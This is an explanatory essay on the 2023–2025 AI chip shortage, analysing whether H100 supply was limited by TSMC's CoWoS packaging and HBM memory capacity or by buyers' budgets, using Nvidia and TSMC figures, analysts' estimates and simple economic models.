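# The AI chip shortages of 2023 to 2025 and what they show about the limits on scaling

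## The question and how an AI accelerator is made

During the AI chip shortage of 2023 to 2025, companies wanted more AI processors than the semiconductor industry could deliver. The shortage began in early 2023, a few months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Buyers most wanted the H100, which the American company Nvidia designs and other firms manufacture. The H100 is an accelerator, a chip for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Google's TPU is another. In July 2023, Patel, Xie and Wong expected the H100 to stay sold out until the first quarter of 2024 (*AI Capacity Constraints*, 2023). In February 2024, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was still assuring investors, "We allocate fairly" (Robison, 2024). Allocation is the seller's decision on how many scarce chips each customer may buy.

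Many of the chips went to hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta. Their capital spending (spending on long-lived assets such as factories, data centers and servers) paid for much of the growth in AI computing. The question is whether money or factory output set how fast AI compute grew in those years. The market was supply-limited if buyers would have taken more chips at the going price but the industry could not make more in the period. It was budget-limited if sellers had more chips to offer at that price but buyers could not or would not pay for them.

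The answer bears on whether there is a hardware overhang. The term has several senses, but here it means computing hardware that exists, or that developers could quickly buy, but that is not yet used for frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. If budgets were the limit, a developer with a better method or bolder investors could have bought a much larger machine within months, and the best models might have improved abruptly. If factories were the limit, the market held no such reserve, and a developer who wanted more chips quickly had to wait for new output or take them from other users. Even then, some overhang could remain because developers can switch chips from running chatbots for customers to training, though how much this adds is disputed.

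### From silicon wafer to data center

Making an H100 starts with the logic die, the piece of silicon that does the computing. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to other firms' designs, produces it in Tainan at Fab 18 (a fab is a chip factory) using a manufacturing process named 4N. Machines build up the circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a disc of silicon 300 millimeters across. Nvidia says the die has over 80 billion transistors. According to Patel and colleagues, the die covers 814 square millimeters, and the machines that print the circuits can expose a field of at most 26 by 33 millimeters, or 858 square millimeters. The H100 die is therefore about as large as a single die can be, and only about sixty fit on a wafer. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, says that typically 50 to 85 percent of dies work on leading-edge processes, with lower yields for larger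 dies. That would leave thirty to fifty working dies per wafer.

Memory makers produce high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which sits beside the logic die and feeds it data. A model's numerical weights have to travel from memory to the processor repeatedly, and the processor sits idle when it runs out of data. To make an HBM stack, the manufacturer piles eight thin chips of DRAM, a computer's ordinary working memory, on a controller die and connects them with vertical wires that run through the silicon. Each stack has a connection 1,024 bits wide, compared with 64 bits for an ordinary DDR5 memory module. The common version of the H100 has five 16-gigabyte stacks, 80 gigabytes in all, and a blank piece of silicon in a sixth position to keep the package rigid. Nvidia gives the memory's speed as 3 terabytes per second, enough to read all 80 gigabytes about 37 times a second. In mid-2023, only the South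 Korean company SK Hynix shipped this generation of memory, HBM3, in volume.

Five stacks have more than five thousand data lines, and an ordinary circuit board cannot hold wiring that dense. TSMC instead joins the logic dies and HBM on one base, using a packaging process called CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. TechPowerUp (2023), drawing on the market researcher TrendForce, described the process in two parts. In the chip-on-wafer part, TSMC mounts the logic die and the memory stacks side by side on an interposer, a sheet of silicon about a tenth of a millimeter thick that carries only wiring. This shortens the distance from memory to processor from centimeters to millimeters. In the on-substrate part, solder bumps fix this assembly to a larger base with the external connections. Nearly every leading accelerator, whoever designed it, was packaged on these TSMC lines.

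Testing happens before and after that step. Wafers from the fab first spend one to four weeks in test and dicing, where the manufacturer finds the bad dies so that it doesn't package them with good memory. A final test follows packaging. If a package fails, the manufacturer throws away the die and all its memory, which is expensive. Epoch AI estimates that 95 to 99 percent of packages succeed with the mature form of CoWoS that the H100 uses.

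The finished accelerator goes onto a circuit board, and a server maker adds networking, storage and power supplies. The servers go into racks, and the racks into a data center with enough electricity and cooling to run them. An H100 can't train a model until it is installed and powered, so the data center counts as part of the supply chain even though no chipmaker controls it.

Lead time is the time from placing an order to receiving the goods or, for a factory, from deciding on new capacity to using it. Epoch AI places the fabrication of the logic die roughly 16 weeks before an accelerator ships and packaging roughly 8 weeks before, with the memory already on hand when packaging starts. Its newer estimates for logic are shorter, at 10 weeks in its methodology, which counts back only to the day the finished wafer leaves the fab, and 12 weeks in its explanatory notes. None of these figures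 covers the whole time needed to make a chip from a blank wafer. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American trade group, puts the time inside the fab at 12 weeks on average and 14 to 20 weeks for advanced processes, in an article that EMSNow reprinted. With another 10 weeks for everything after the fab, an H100 takes around half a year to make, even with no queue.

### Output is the smallest of the supplies

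One H100 needs one good die, five stacks of memory and one place on the packaging line. Nobody can ship it with four-fifths of its parts, or substitute spare wafers for missing memory. Output therefore follows a minimum rule:

accelerators shipped = y × min(good dies, HBM stacks ÷ 5, packaging places)

Here "min" picks the smallest of the three quantities and y is the share of packages that pass the final test.

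In an invented example, one quarter's supply is 150,000 good dies, 600,000 memory stacks (enough for 120,000 accelerators) and 100,000 packaging places, and y is 97 percent. Packaging is the limit, so 97,000 accelerators ship. Another 50,000 dies would not raise output. Doubling packaging capacity would raise it by only 20 percent, to 116,400, because memory would then be the limit. This is why customers can still face shortages after a factory expands enormously, and why the scarce part often changes from one year to the next.

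The quantities in the formula also apply to different weeks. By Epoch AI's longer timing, an accelerator that ships at the end of June needs a die from early March and a packaging slot from early May. Extra packaging capacity at TSMC in May can raise June shipments only if spare dies are already available.

In 2023 TSMC had enough capacity to make the wafers for AI chips. Sales of personal computers and phones had slumped, and Patel and colleagues found that TSMC was using less than 70 percent of its capacity on the family of processes that includes the H100's. Nvidia ordered wafers well before it needed them, and TSMC kept them, almost finished, in what the industry calls a die bank until the packaging lines had room. Customers waited months for H100s while the chip's most intricate part was in storage. According to TrendForce's *AI GPU Bottleneck Explained* (2023), Charlie Boyle, the Nvidia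 vice president in charge of its DGX systems, also blamed the shortage on packaging, not wafers.

This is because phone and computer makers also buy leading-edge wafers in great quantities. When their orders fall, or when an AI company offers better terms, wafers become available for AI chips. HBM and CoWoS had few other customers, so suppliers had little capacity to divert if AI orders doubled. Even in 2025, Epoch AI estimates, the four largest designers of AI chips took over 90 percent of the world's HBM and CoWoS capacity but only about 12 percent of advanced logic.

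The same rule applies to the computing power a developer can use, which is limited by the scarcest of three things: delivered accelerators, the servers and network equipment they need, and data-center space with electric power. Epoch AI's component estimates leave out everything beyond the chip package, so they could show fast growth in chip output in a year when usable compute did not grow fast.

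### Raise the price, or keep it and ration

Suppose that factories can ship 100,000 accelerators this year and nobody can change that number before next January. At $20,000 each, buyers used to want exactly 100,000. Then a new product makes AI look far more profitable, and buyers want 200,000 at the same price. Suppose also that each $1,000 increase in price reduces demand by 5,000 chips.

A seller can clear the market by raising the price to $40,000, which cuts demand by 100,000 and leaves nobody waiting. The seller's revenue doubles from $2 billion to $4 billion, but the supply of accelerators stays at 100,000. Buyers who gave up will truthfully say that they lacked the money.

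A seller who keeps the price at $20,000 still takes in $2 billion but now has 100,000 unfilled orders, so someone has to decide who gets the chips. The buyers who get them hold chips worth more than they paid, and can rent them out at rates that reflect a $40,000 price. The shortage can then show up in rental rates even if the posted price stays the same.

Total computing is the same in both cases, because the factories set it. At the higher price, though, there is no queue, and every customer who misses out lacks the budget. Neither definition quite fits the $40,000 market, because buyers want no more chips than they get at that price, but sellers could not provide more at that price either. It differs from a budget-limited market in that new spending only raises the price further. If buyers had instead wanted only 80,000 chips at $20,000, then 20,000 would have sat in a warehouse, or the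 factories would have run below capacity, and any new spending would have brought more computing almost at once.

In an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Jensen Huang* (2026), Huang said that Nvidia quotes a price and stands by it, even if demand "goes through the roof." He said the company never sells to the highest bidder and fills orders in the order they arrive, though it may skip a customer whose data center is not ready. This is Nvidia's own account, and a company can keep its quoted prices steady while still setting them high. If the account is roughly right, scarcity should show up more in the queue for chips and in rental prices than in Nvidia's list prices.

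A shortage can also outlast a rising price. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed how in a study of the American market for engineers and scientists, and his model carries over to chips. Arrow (1958), in *Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands*, treats a shortage as unfilled orders at the current price and assumes that the price climbs in proportion to it. For a single market his equations reduce to two:

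dp/dt = kX

dX/dt = e − mkX

The price is p and the shortage is X. Demand grows at a constant rate e, k measures how quickly the price reacts to a shortage, and m measures how much a higher price reduces the shortage by discouraging buyers and increasing supply. In a textbook market, demand jumps once and the price rises until the shortage ends. When demand keeps growing, the shortage rises toward a fixed level, e/(mk), and stays there while the price keeps climbing at the rate e/m.

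Suppose demand for the year's chips grows by 10,000 every month, each $1 increase in the price reduces the shortage by 5 chips, and the seller raises the price by $2 a month for every 100 unfilled orders. The shortage settles at 100,000 chips, and the price rises by $2,000 a month for as long as demand keeps growing. If the seller raises the price twice as fast for the same number of unfilled orders, the shortage halves, but the price still ends up rising by $2,000 a month. If the seller doesn't raise the price in response to unfilled orders (k = 0), which is close to the policy Huang describes, the shortage grows by 10,000 chips a month until new factories open or demand stops growing.

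Arrow's result holds even if supply is growing, as long as demand grows faster. A two-year shortage therefore doesn't prove that factories failed to increase output. They may have increased it quickly, but not as quickly as demand grew.

Some of the orders in a queue can also be fictitious. *The Bullwhip Effect in Supply Chains* (Lee, Padmanabhan and Whang, 1997) describes how customers inflate their orders when a manufacturer rations by filling the same fraction of each one. Customers who expect to receive half of what they order will order twice what they need. In the invented market above, real demand is 200,000 chips and output is 100,000. If every buyer doubles its order, there are 400,000 orders and 300,000 go unfilled, which is three times the true shortfall, yet each buyer receives the same number of chips as before. When the factories double their output to 200,000 the next year,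 buyers have all the chips they need and drop the other 200,000 orders.

Several times in the 1980s, computer makers expected a shortage of DRAM chips, placed the same order with several suppliers, took delivery from the quickest and canceled the rest, although consumption had not risen. When Hewlett-Packard rationed its LaserJet III printer, it could not tell real orders from padding. Many resellers canceled once it lifted the limits, and surplus stock and needless new capacity cost the company millions of dollars. *Ration Gaming and the Bullwhip Effect*, which covers 3,251 products in one supplier's network of 73 stores over 1,370 days, confirmed from transaction records that scarcity at the supplier set off runs in which stores rushed to build private stocks. An H100 buyer in 2023 had good reason to do the same, so the length of the queue alone does not show whether a limit will last for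 years or buyers are exaggerating it.

### Five tests

Better evidence comes from putting several signs together. Five of them give different predictions depending on which limit was in force.

| Test | If factories set the limit | If budgets set the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Unfilled orders at the posted price | Many, from buyers who install chips as soon as they arrive | Few, or mostly padding that buyers later cancel |
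| Waiting times | Well beyond the time that production takes | Close to production time, or immediate delivery from stock |
| Prices and margins | Rising prices or margins, and high rents for installed chips | Discounts, falling rents and thinner margins |
| Use of factory capacity | Near full at the scarcest step | Spare capacity at every step |
| Effect of extra money | The queue changes order and total output stays put | Total output rises |

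Unfilled orders are hard to interpret without knowing how much stock buyers already hold. During the general chip shortage that followed the pandemic, the US government asked companies about their stocks, and more than 150 responded. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Results from Semiconductor Supply Chain Request for Information* (2022) recorded that buyers' typical stocks of the chips they found hardest to get had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than 5 in 2021. Hoarding would have increased those stocks, so the orders reflected real need. The equivalent measure for AI is the number of accelerators that companies have bought but not yet switched on. A large number could mean that companies had ordered more than they needed, or that power or buildings had become scarcer than chips.

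A waiting time indicates a shortage only if it is longer than the time needed to make the chip. An H100 takes about half a year to make, so a customer who waits five months for one that TSMC began after the order came in has not faced a shortage. A wait of eleven months suggests one. Waits can fall either because capacity has grown or because customers have canceled orders, so a shorter wait alone doesn't show that supply has improved.

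High prices also need to be interpreted with caution. A seller without close rivals can earn a very large margin, which is the share of the selling price left after the cost of making the product, even while its suppliers' factories are half idle. A change in the margin is therefore better evidence of scarcity than its level. Rents react quickly to supply and demand, but they can understate scarcity, because the rent on an H100 can also fall when Nvidia has released a faster chip.

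SIA's *Increasing Chip Production* (2022) counts factory use above 80 percent as "full" in the long run, because machines need maintenance, and shows the industry above 95 percent in every month from December 2020. This industry-wide average doesn't show whether AI chips are scarce. The U.S. Department of Commerce found that the worst shortages of 2021 were in particular older types of chip, including some for cars and medical devices, and in 2023 TSMC's fab for the H100 had plenty of spare capacity while its packaging lines did not. Under the minimum rule, the number to watch is the one for the scarcest step. TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so outsiders have to rely on analysts' estimates.

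The effect of extra money comes closest to what the two definitions mean. It is also the hardest to observe, because no one can see what would have happened if buyers had spent twice as much. One can only see where particular sums went. A company that pays a cloud provider a premium for immediate access gets chips sooner than another customer, but no additional chips are made. Putting money toward a memory maker's next production line may lead to more chips, though later. Chip designers do this largely through supply commitments, which are promises to pay suppliers for future components and capacity. These promises make it less risky for suppliers to add capacity.

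### One buyer or the industry, one year or five

Any one buyer can usually get more chips by paying more, even when the industry as a whole cannot. In the invented market, a developer with 5,000 of the year's 100,000 accelerators could quadruple its share to 20,000 by renting from cloud companies or buying from firms that value their chips less. The total would stay the same, and everyone else would have 80,000 instead of 95,000. A single laboratory can thus be budget-limited in a supply-limited industry, and the largest training runs can for a while grow much faster than chip production. A laboratory with plenty of cash can also be held back by its place in a seller's allocation while chips go to less eager users. Individual companies' statements that they can or "cannot get GPUs" are therefore weak evidence about the total supply.

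The more computing a buyer wants, the less of it can come from existing capacity, and the longer it takes to get. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) sorts investments by what delays them. A developer who needs less than $30 million of computing can rent it almost immediately. Buying tens of thousands of chips, for up to $1 billion, takes about half a year. At around $3 billion the buyer needs a new data center, which normally takes one to two years, although Elon Musk's company xAI finished its Colossus site, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. At around $30 billion the chipmaker has to refit an existing fab with new machines, which takes about two years, and at $300 billion somebody has to build new leading-edge fabs, which takes four to five. Each tenfold increase in scale adds roughly a year. These are best guesses drawn from a handful of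 projects, and Colossus shows that a determined builder can be much faster, but it is hard to dispute that larger investments take longer.

Estimates of how quickly factories can grow differ partly because they measure different periods. SIA estimates that an average fab takes 18 to 24 months to build. Epoch AI's estimate of four to five years starts when investors make a credible commitment and includes permits, construction and the slow improvement of yields at the leading edge. Huang told Dwarkesh Patel in 2026 that no bottleneck in chip production lasts longer than two or three years once suppliers see the demand, and cited CoWoS, which had doubled repeatedly over two years. Huang benefits if customers believe that supply is coming and suppliers believe that demand will last, and Patel said other guests had told him the exact opposite. Whichever estimate is right, there seems to be room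 for a lot of growth over ten years. *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production* (Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt, 2025) found a significant expansion of manufacturing plausible, with a shortage of skilled people as the main constraint on the most extreme scenarios.

Within a year, factory capacity is nearly fixed and no amount of money adds much to it, so a shortage can be a supply limit. Over five years, the same shortage can be a spending limit, because capacity depends mostly on what companies chose to spend. Those companies include TSMC and the memory makers, which have to invest before they know whether the orders will still be there. With a lead time of two years, the wafer capacity of early 2024 came from decisions made in early 2022, before ChatGPT existed.

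## 2023: demand for H100s outruns packaging capacity

Shortly before the shortage, Nvidia had too many chips. Huang told shareholders in Nvidia's *Annual Review* (2023) that in 2022 the company's supply chain had "swung from severe shortage to excess." Revenue did not grow in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, and Nvidia finished the year with $5.2 billion of inventory, about twice as much as a year earlier. At the rate Nvidia was then selling, this inventory would have lasted about seven months. Nvidia also makes chips for video games, so AI hardware was only part of the stock. But revenue from its data center business, which sells AI accelerators and the equipment that networks them, fell from about $3.8 billion in August to October 2022 to about $3.6 billion in the next three months.

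OpenAI released ChatGPT on November 30, 2022, during the weaker of those two quarters. By Huang's account it passed 100 million users within a few months. Each answer takes computing time, so OpenAI needed more accelerators just to keep the service running, and companies that wanted to compete with it needed them to train models of their own. Clay Pascal spoke to cloud executives and AI founders that summer for a widely shared post. Many of the new customers were start-ups, Pascal (2023), in *Nvidia H100 GPUs*, found, and they were signing three-year contracts worth $10 million to $50 million for a few hundred to a few thousand GPUs. (A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the type of chip to which the H100 belongs.)

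Nvidia could not increase supply quickly, because an H100 takes around half a year to make. In the autumn of 2022, when Nvidia had more stock than it wanted, TSMC probably started making many of the chips that Nvidia sold between February and April 2023. Nvidia's own forecasts therefore contributed to the earliest part of the shortage. When the company reported its results for those months, its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said it had secured far more supply for the second half of the year than for the first.

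### Sales quadruple during a shortage

Kress was right about the second half. The table combines figures from Nvidia (2023) and Nvidia (2024). Missing figures for the April and July quarters come from Pascal's post and from subtraction. Nvidia's fiscal 2024 ran from late January 2023 to late January 2024, so it nearly matches calendar 2023.

| Quarter | Data center revenue | Cost of everything Nvidia sold | Nvidia's gross margin |
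|---|---|---|---|
| Aug–Oct 2022 | about $3.8 billion | $2.8 billion | 53.6% |
| Nov 2022–Jan 2023 | about $3.6 billion | $2.2 billion | 63.3% |
| Feb–Apr 2023 | $4.28 billion | $2.5 billion | 64.6% |
| May–Jul 2023 | $10.3 billion | $4.0 billion | 70.1% |
| Aug–Oct 2023 | $14.5 billion | $4.7 billion | 74.0% |
| Nov 2023–Jan 2024 | $18.4 billion | $5.3 billion | 76.0% |

Nvidia's data center revenue rose to 4.3 times its first-quarter level by the last quarter of fiscal 2024, and totaled about $47.5 billion for the year. Customers complained of a shortage throughout, even though the industry delivered more AI hardware every quarter. Arrow's model describes this kind of lasting shortage. Dylan Patel said in an interview during the H100's rise (The Inside View, *Dylan Patel on the Deep Learning Supply Chain*) that Nvidia was shipping more data-center computing power that year than in its entire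 previous history. Part of the increase came from the design of the H100, which he estimated had four to five times the computing power of its predecessor, the A100.

Revenue growth overstates how many more chips Nvidia sold. Data center revenue rose 4.3 times, while the cost of all the goods Nvidia sold only doubled. The cost of the AI hardware alone must have risen faster than that, since the gaming business grew by only 15 percent over the year, but Nvidia was also earning more on each dollar of production. Some of this increase in margin may reflect higher prices, and some the switch from the A100 to the more profitable H100. Margins would be expected to rise if factory capacity limited supply, though a new product without close rivals could also raise them.

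Nvidia's inventory is better evidence. It was $5.3 billion in January 2024, almost the same as a year before, but sales had risen so much that it would have lasted three months instead of seven. If buyers had been running out of money, unsold chips should have piled up.

The jump from $4.28 billion to $10.3 billion in one quarter is harder to explain, because packaging capacity can't more than double in three months. Nvidia had inventory to sell, and the H100 sold for more than the A100. TSMC's lines may also have had some spare capacity in the spring. Shilov's *TSMC Adds Advanced Packaging Capacity to Meet Nvidia Demands* cites a report in the Taiwanese newspaper DigiTimes that demand for CoWoS far exceeded capacity, and that extra orders from Nvidia would significantly raise the lines' utilization. Both claims can be true only if some of the lines were not yet full.

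### Why packaging was the bottleneck

In July, on TSMC's *Q2 2023 Earnings Call* (2023), chief executive C. C. Wei said that the company had no problem making wafers for accelerators, but that its CoWoS packaging capacity was very tight and it could hardly give customers everything they needed. He expected relief toward the end of 2024 and said that TSMC would double its CoWoS capacity that year.

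Other figures from the call also suggest that wafers were not in short supply. TSMC expected its revenue to fall by around 10 percent in 2023, and its chief financial officer blamed shrinking margins mainly on underused factories. AI processors brought in only about 6 percent of revenue. When an analyst asked whether almost every product other than AI would be weak in the second half, Wei answered, "You got it." Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* says logic wafers, packaging and HBM have all been in tight supply since 2023. That is hard to reconcile with what TSMC reported about wafers that year, and TSMC was in a better position to know.

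In September 2023, TSMC's chairman, Mark Liu, blamed packaging. "It is the shortage of our CoWoS capacity," he told Nikkei, as Shilov (2023) reported in *TSMC: Short Supply of HPC GPUs to Persist for 1.5 Years*. Liu said that TSMC was trying to meet about 80 percent of its customers' needs and that the shortage should ease in a year and a half, or by early 2025. TrendForce's *CoWoS Production Surges at TSMC* (2023) reported that a JPMorgan industry survey had found a similar shortfall in August, with supply 20 to 30 percent short, CoWoS a key bottleneck and HBM also scarce.

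If TSMC was meeting exactly 80 percent of its customers' needs, a quarter more capacity would have ended the shortage immediately. TSMC was about to add much more than that, but Liu still expected to need 18 months to catch up, so he must have thought orders would keep rising. His figure also refers to TSMC's customers, who are mostly chip designers. The companies waiting for Nvidia's servers were further down the supply chain, and their orders could have been further from being met, or more inflated.

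Nvidia's best-known statement on the shortage was vaguer than the press made it. Boyle, who ran its DGX server business, told VentureBeat in August 2023 that people who spoke of a GPU shortage really meant a shortage or backlog of "some component on the board, not the GPU itself." Tom's Hardware's *NVIDIA: GPU Supply Issues Involve Packaging, Not Chip Wafers* quoted the same words and said he meant CoWoS packaging, but that link seems to be the reporter's. It was a reasonable guess given what TSMC was saying, though "component on the board" is an odd description of a packaging process. Boyle also said that Nvidia was "building plenty," that much of the cloud companies' trouble came from capacity already sold to other customers, and that people would eventually see that "somebody did bad planning." TSMC's statements are better evidence that packaging was the limit, because Boyle didn't name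 packaging and, being in charge of selling these machines, had little reason to blame his own company's forecasts.

Interposer production was the hardest part of CoWoS to expand. SemiAnalysis's *AI Expansion Supply Chain Analysis* explains that making an interposer resembles ordinary wafer fabrication, so it needs some of the same kinds of machines. TrendForce (2024) cited JPMorgan's view that the main difficulty was making the vertical connections through the silicon. These require high-precision equipment with long delivery times, and TSMC has to repeatedly stop its existing machines for cleaning and inspection.

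Other companies tried to ease the packaging shortage. The Taiwanese chipmaker UMC was preparing to make 5,000 to 6,000 interposer wafers a month by the second half of 2024, and the packaging firms Amkor and ASE offered to take on other steps. But JPMorgan's analyst expected these lines to have trouble with a chip as new as the H100, and thought they might mostly package older chips such as the A100.

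Memory was nearly as scarce, and Nvidia still depended on SK Hynix for all or most of its HBM3. According to Pascal, SK Hynix had raised its output but Nvidia wanted more, and Samsung and Micron had not yet managed to increase production. Nvidia could partly avoid the HBM3 shortage with the version of the H100 that plugs into a standard server slot, which uses the older HBM2e. But that version made up only 20 to 30 percent of demand, and it also needed CoWoS capacity.

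### From packaging wafers to finished chips

TSMC's CoWoS lines were processing 8,000 to 9,000 wafers a month in mid-2023, according to the DigiTimes report. Turning that into chips takes two more numbers:

finished chips = CoWoS wafers × packages per wafer × packaging yield

Packaging yield is close to 100 percent, so the number of packages per wafer matters more, and some press reports got that number wrong. Shilov assumed "about 60-ish" GPUs per wafer and concluded that the extra 10,000 CoWoS wafers TSMC had reportedly promised Nvidia for 2023 would yield about 600,000 GPUs. About sixty H100 logic dies fit on a wafer at the fab, but a CoWoS wafer holds interposers, and fewer of those fit because each must hold the logic die and all the memory around it.

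Epoch AI estimates packages per wafer by laying out the parts to find the interposer's size, then counting how many interposers fit on a 300-millimeter wafer. The H100 die measures about 26 by 31 millimeters and has three memory positions on each side. Epoch AI allows 11 by 11 millimeters for each position. Three stacks in a column are therefore 33 millimeters tall, and the die with a stack on both sides is 48 millimeters wide. With small gaps, the interposer is about 49 by 35 millimeters, roughly twice the area of the die. If the outer 3 millimeters of the wafer are unusable, a regular grid holds 28 interposers, and shifting the rows sideways makes room for 30.

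JPMorgan's forecast gives almost the same answer. The bank expected Nvidia to account for 60 percent of CoWoS demand in 2023 and TSMC to produce 1.8 to 1.9 million H100s. At 8,000 to 9,000 wafers a month, 60 percent of a year's capacity is 58,000 to 65,000 wafers, so the forecast implies 28 to 33 packages per wafer.

At 8,500 wafers a month, 29 packages per wafer and a 97 percent yield, TSMC could finish about 239,000 packages of this size a month for all its customers. 3D InCites' *Is CoWoS Capacity Causing a GPU Shortage* (2023) reported that Nvidia had booked 40 percent of the coming year's capacity. DigiTimes later put Nvidia's share at about half for 2024, and JPMorgan estimated 60 percent.

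| Nvidia's share of CoWoS | Chips per month | Chips per quarter | Chips per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 96,000 | 287,000 | 1.15 million |
| 50% | 120,000 | 359,000 | 1.43 million |
| 60% | 143,000 | 430,000 | 1.72 million |

These totals cover all of Nvidia's chips with this type of packaging, including A100s and the versions sold in China, and they are consistent with its sales. Epoch AI estimates that accelerators make up 80 to 85 percent of Nvidia's data center revenue and that an H100 cost $20,000 to $40,000. Nvidia's accelerator sales for the May–July quarter would then be $8.2 billion to $8.8 billion, and 359,000 chips would have sold for an average of about $24,000. If each wafer had produced sixty packages and Nvidia had received half the capacity, it would have had almost 3 million chips a year. Even at $20,000 each, those chips would have brought in about $59 billion, well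 above Nvidia's entire data center revenue of $47.5 billion.

Expanding packaging capacity would also have required more memory. Another 1,000 CoWoS wafers a month would have held 29,000 H100s, which would have needed 145,000 more stacks of memory, nearly all from SK Hynix.

TSMC expanded its packaging capacity faster than most outsiders expected. In June, TrendForce projected 12,000 wafers a month by the end of 2023, according to TechPowerUp, and DigiTimes projected 11,000, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD and Nvidia GPUs Consume Lion's Share of TSMC's CoWoS Capacity*. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC reached 13,000 to 16,000, an increase of 50 to 90 percent from mid-year. Nvidia's data center revenue rose by 79 percent between the May–July quarter and the quarter that ended in January. The match is rough, because chips sold in January had been packaged in the autumn, before the lines reached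 their year-end capacity. Still, sales seem to have grown about as fast as packaging could, which is what would happen if packaging were the limit.

### How many H100s did buyers want?

Nobody published the size of the queue for H100s. In August 2023, Pascal made the most widely quoted estimate by adding up guesses about individual companies.

| Buyer | H100s that Pascal thought they might want |
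|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50,000 |
| Inflection, a chatbot start-up | 22,000 |
| Meta | 25,000, or "100k or more" |
| Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services and Oracle | 30,000 each, 120,000 in all |
| CoreWeave, Lambda and other smaller clouds | 100,000 in all |
| The AI developers Anthropic, Helsing, Mistral and Character | 10,000 each, 40,000 in all |
| Total | about 432,000 |

At about $35,000 each, 432,000 H100s would cost roughly $15 billion. That count is based on the higher figure for Meta, and it drops to 357,000 with the lower one.

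Pascal called the numbers "total ballparks and guessing" and warned that they could be "wildly overstated." He knew he had counted some chips twice, under both the cloud company that would buy them and the AI developer that would rent them. According to his post, OpenAI was renting from Azure, Inflection from Azure and CoreWeave, Anthropic from Amazon and Google, and Character from Google. Without those four developers, the total falls to 340,000, or to 265,000 with the lower figure for Meta. He also left out Chinese companies, which were buying a modified H100 called the H800, and banks and trading firms, some of which were ordering thousands of GPUs.

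The figures cover all the H100s each company wanted, not just those it was still waiting for. Pascal thought that Google Cloud already had about 25,000 and that CoreWeave had bookings for 35,000 to 40,000. Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection's chief executive, told him that all 22,000 of its chips would be running by December. Pascal still concluded that demand might exceed supply by a few hundred thousand H100s. Unfilled orders from the companies on his list must have been well below 432,000, though the total for the whole market may have been different.

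According to a figure widely circulated that August, Nvidia would ship about 550,000 H100s in 2023. That was more than the 432,000 that buyers wanted, but there was still a shortage, largely because of timing. Buyers wanted the chips in August, while factories delivered them over the whole year, with more toward the end. At about 120,000 chips a month, making 432,000 would take between three and four months, even if no one else bought any.

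The figure of 550,000 was probably too low as well. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia sold 900 tons of H100 GPUs last quarter* reported an estimate from Omdia, a market research firm, that Nvidia had shipped over 300,000 H100s between April and June alone. Omdia's estimate for the following quarter was about half a million, according to PC Gamer's *Nvidia sells half a million AI chips and bags $14.5 billion*. That may be too high, because at PC Gamer's price of almost $33,000 each, half a million H100s would have cost more than Nvidia's entire data center revenue for the quarter. At Epoch AI's range of prices, Nvidia's accelerator revenue for the year was equivalent to sales of between 950,000 and 2 million H100s. The 550,000 figure could be correct only if A100s and the Chinese versions made up a very large part of Nvidia's sales.

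If so many chips shipped and the queue remained, Pascal's list must have missed a lot of demand. Omdia estimated that Meta received 150,000 H100s in the third quarter of 2023, more than Pascal's high guess of 100,000 for Meta's total demand. Chinese orders also mattered, since an H800 used as much packaging capacity as an H100.

### Orders placed out of fear

Pascal wrote that companies worried about being shut out later were "placing their orders now even when they don't need them yet." An executive at one of the smaller clouds said that scarcity made GPUs look like a competitive advantage, so companies hoarded them, which made them scarcer. Another executive thought that some well-funded start-ups might fail and put their A100s back on the market.

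On TSMC's July call, Charlie Chan, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, raised the same concern. He called the rush an "arms race" and asked how the company could tell whether the demand was real. Liu answered that nobody could extrapolate the "short-term frenzy" into the long term, or even predict whether it would continue into the next year. TSMC estimated demand by assuming that a certain share of data center processors would be AI processors, rather than simply adding up its customers' orders. Liu admitted that TSMC had yet to fit this model to real data.

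Customers who order early out of fear take delivery and pay, unlike those who pad their orders, so their orders count toward a supply limit. But these orders make the limit fragile, because the reason for buying disappears once chips are easy to get. They can also leave hardware idle, creating a small hardware overhang caused by the shortage. No one in 2023 had the figures to distinguish these orders from padded ones or to count either kind.

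Some evidence from 2023 suggests that budgets mattered too. Asked whether AI chips were taking money away from ordinary server processors, Liu said they were, as long as the cloud companies' capital spending was fixed. He expected them to spend more once AI services brought in revenue. In the first half of 2023, then, part of the money for accelerators came out of other purchases, and a fixed budget would have limited how many a company could buy even if supply had been ample. Yet these companies were willing to cut other equipment to buy H100s and still could not get all they asked for. In *Nvidia's Ramp*, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2023) judged in August that Nvidia's inability to raise production had been the main limit on building AI capacity, and the evidence supports this for the middle of 2023.

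### What buyers went without

OpenAI's losses are the best documented. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a lack of GPUs was delaying several plans, which Pascal listed. OpenAI wanted to let customers fine-tune its models, meaning train them further on the customers' own data, rent out dedicated capacity, offer a longer context window of 32,000 tokens (word fragments) so that a model could take in more text at once, and release models that handle images as well as text. Altman said elsewhere that OpenAI was so short of GPUs that "the less people use our products the better." Asked to choose, he preferred more capacity for serving users over more for training, though OpenAI was short of both. Pascal noted that Altman was also advertising the products' popularity, but a company seldom holds back features customers want unless it has to.

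The evidence elsewhere is weaker. An anonymous source told Pascal that Microsoft was rationing GPUs among its employees, who had to queue for them. In its annual report that summer, according to VentureBeat, Microsoft added GPUs to its risk factors, warning of possible outages if it failed to obtain the infrastructure it needed. Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, argued that the shortage was limiting product launches and model training across the industry, but that outsiders could not see it. His claim is plausible but hard to check, because there is no record of the models that companies would otherwise have trained.

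Buyers had few substitutes. AMD made competing chips, but Nvidia's customers had written their software for Nvidia's chips. One cloud executive asked Pascal who would risk almost $300 million on 10,000 AMD chips. A cloud executive said that even a two-month delay to get the software working could let a competitor reach the market first. A machine-learning engineer thought the delay would be far shorter and would hardly matter.

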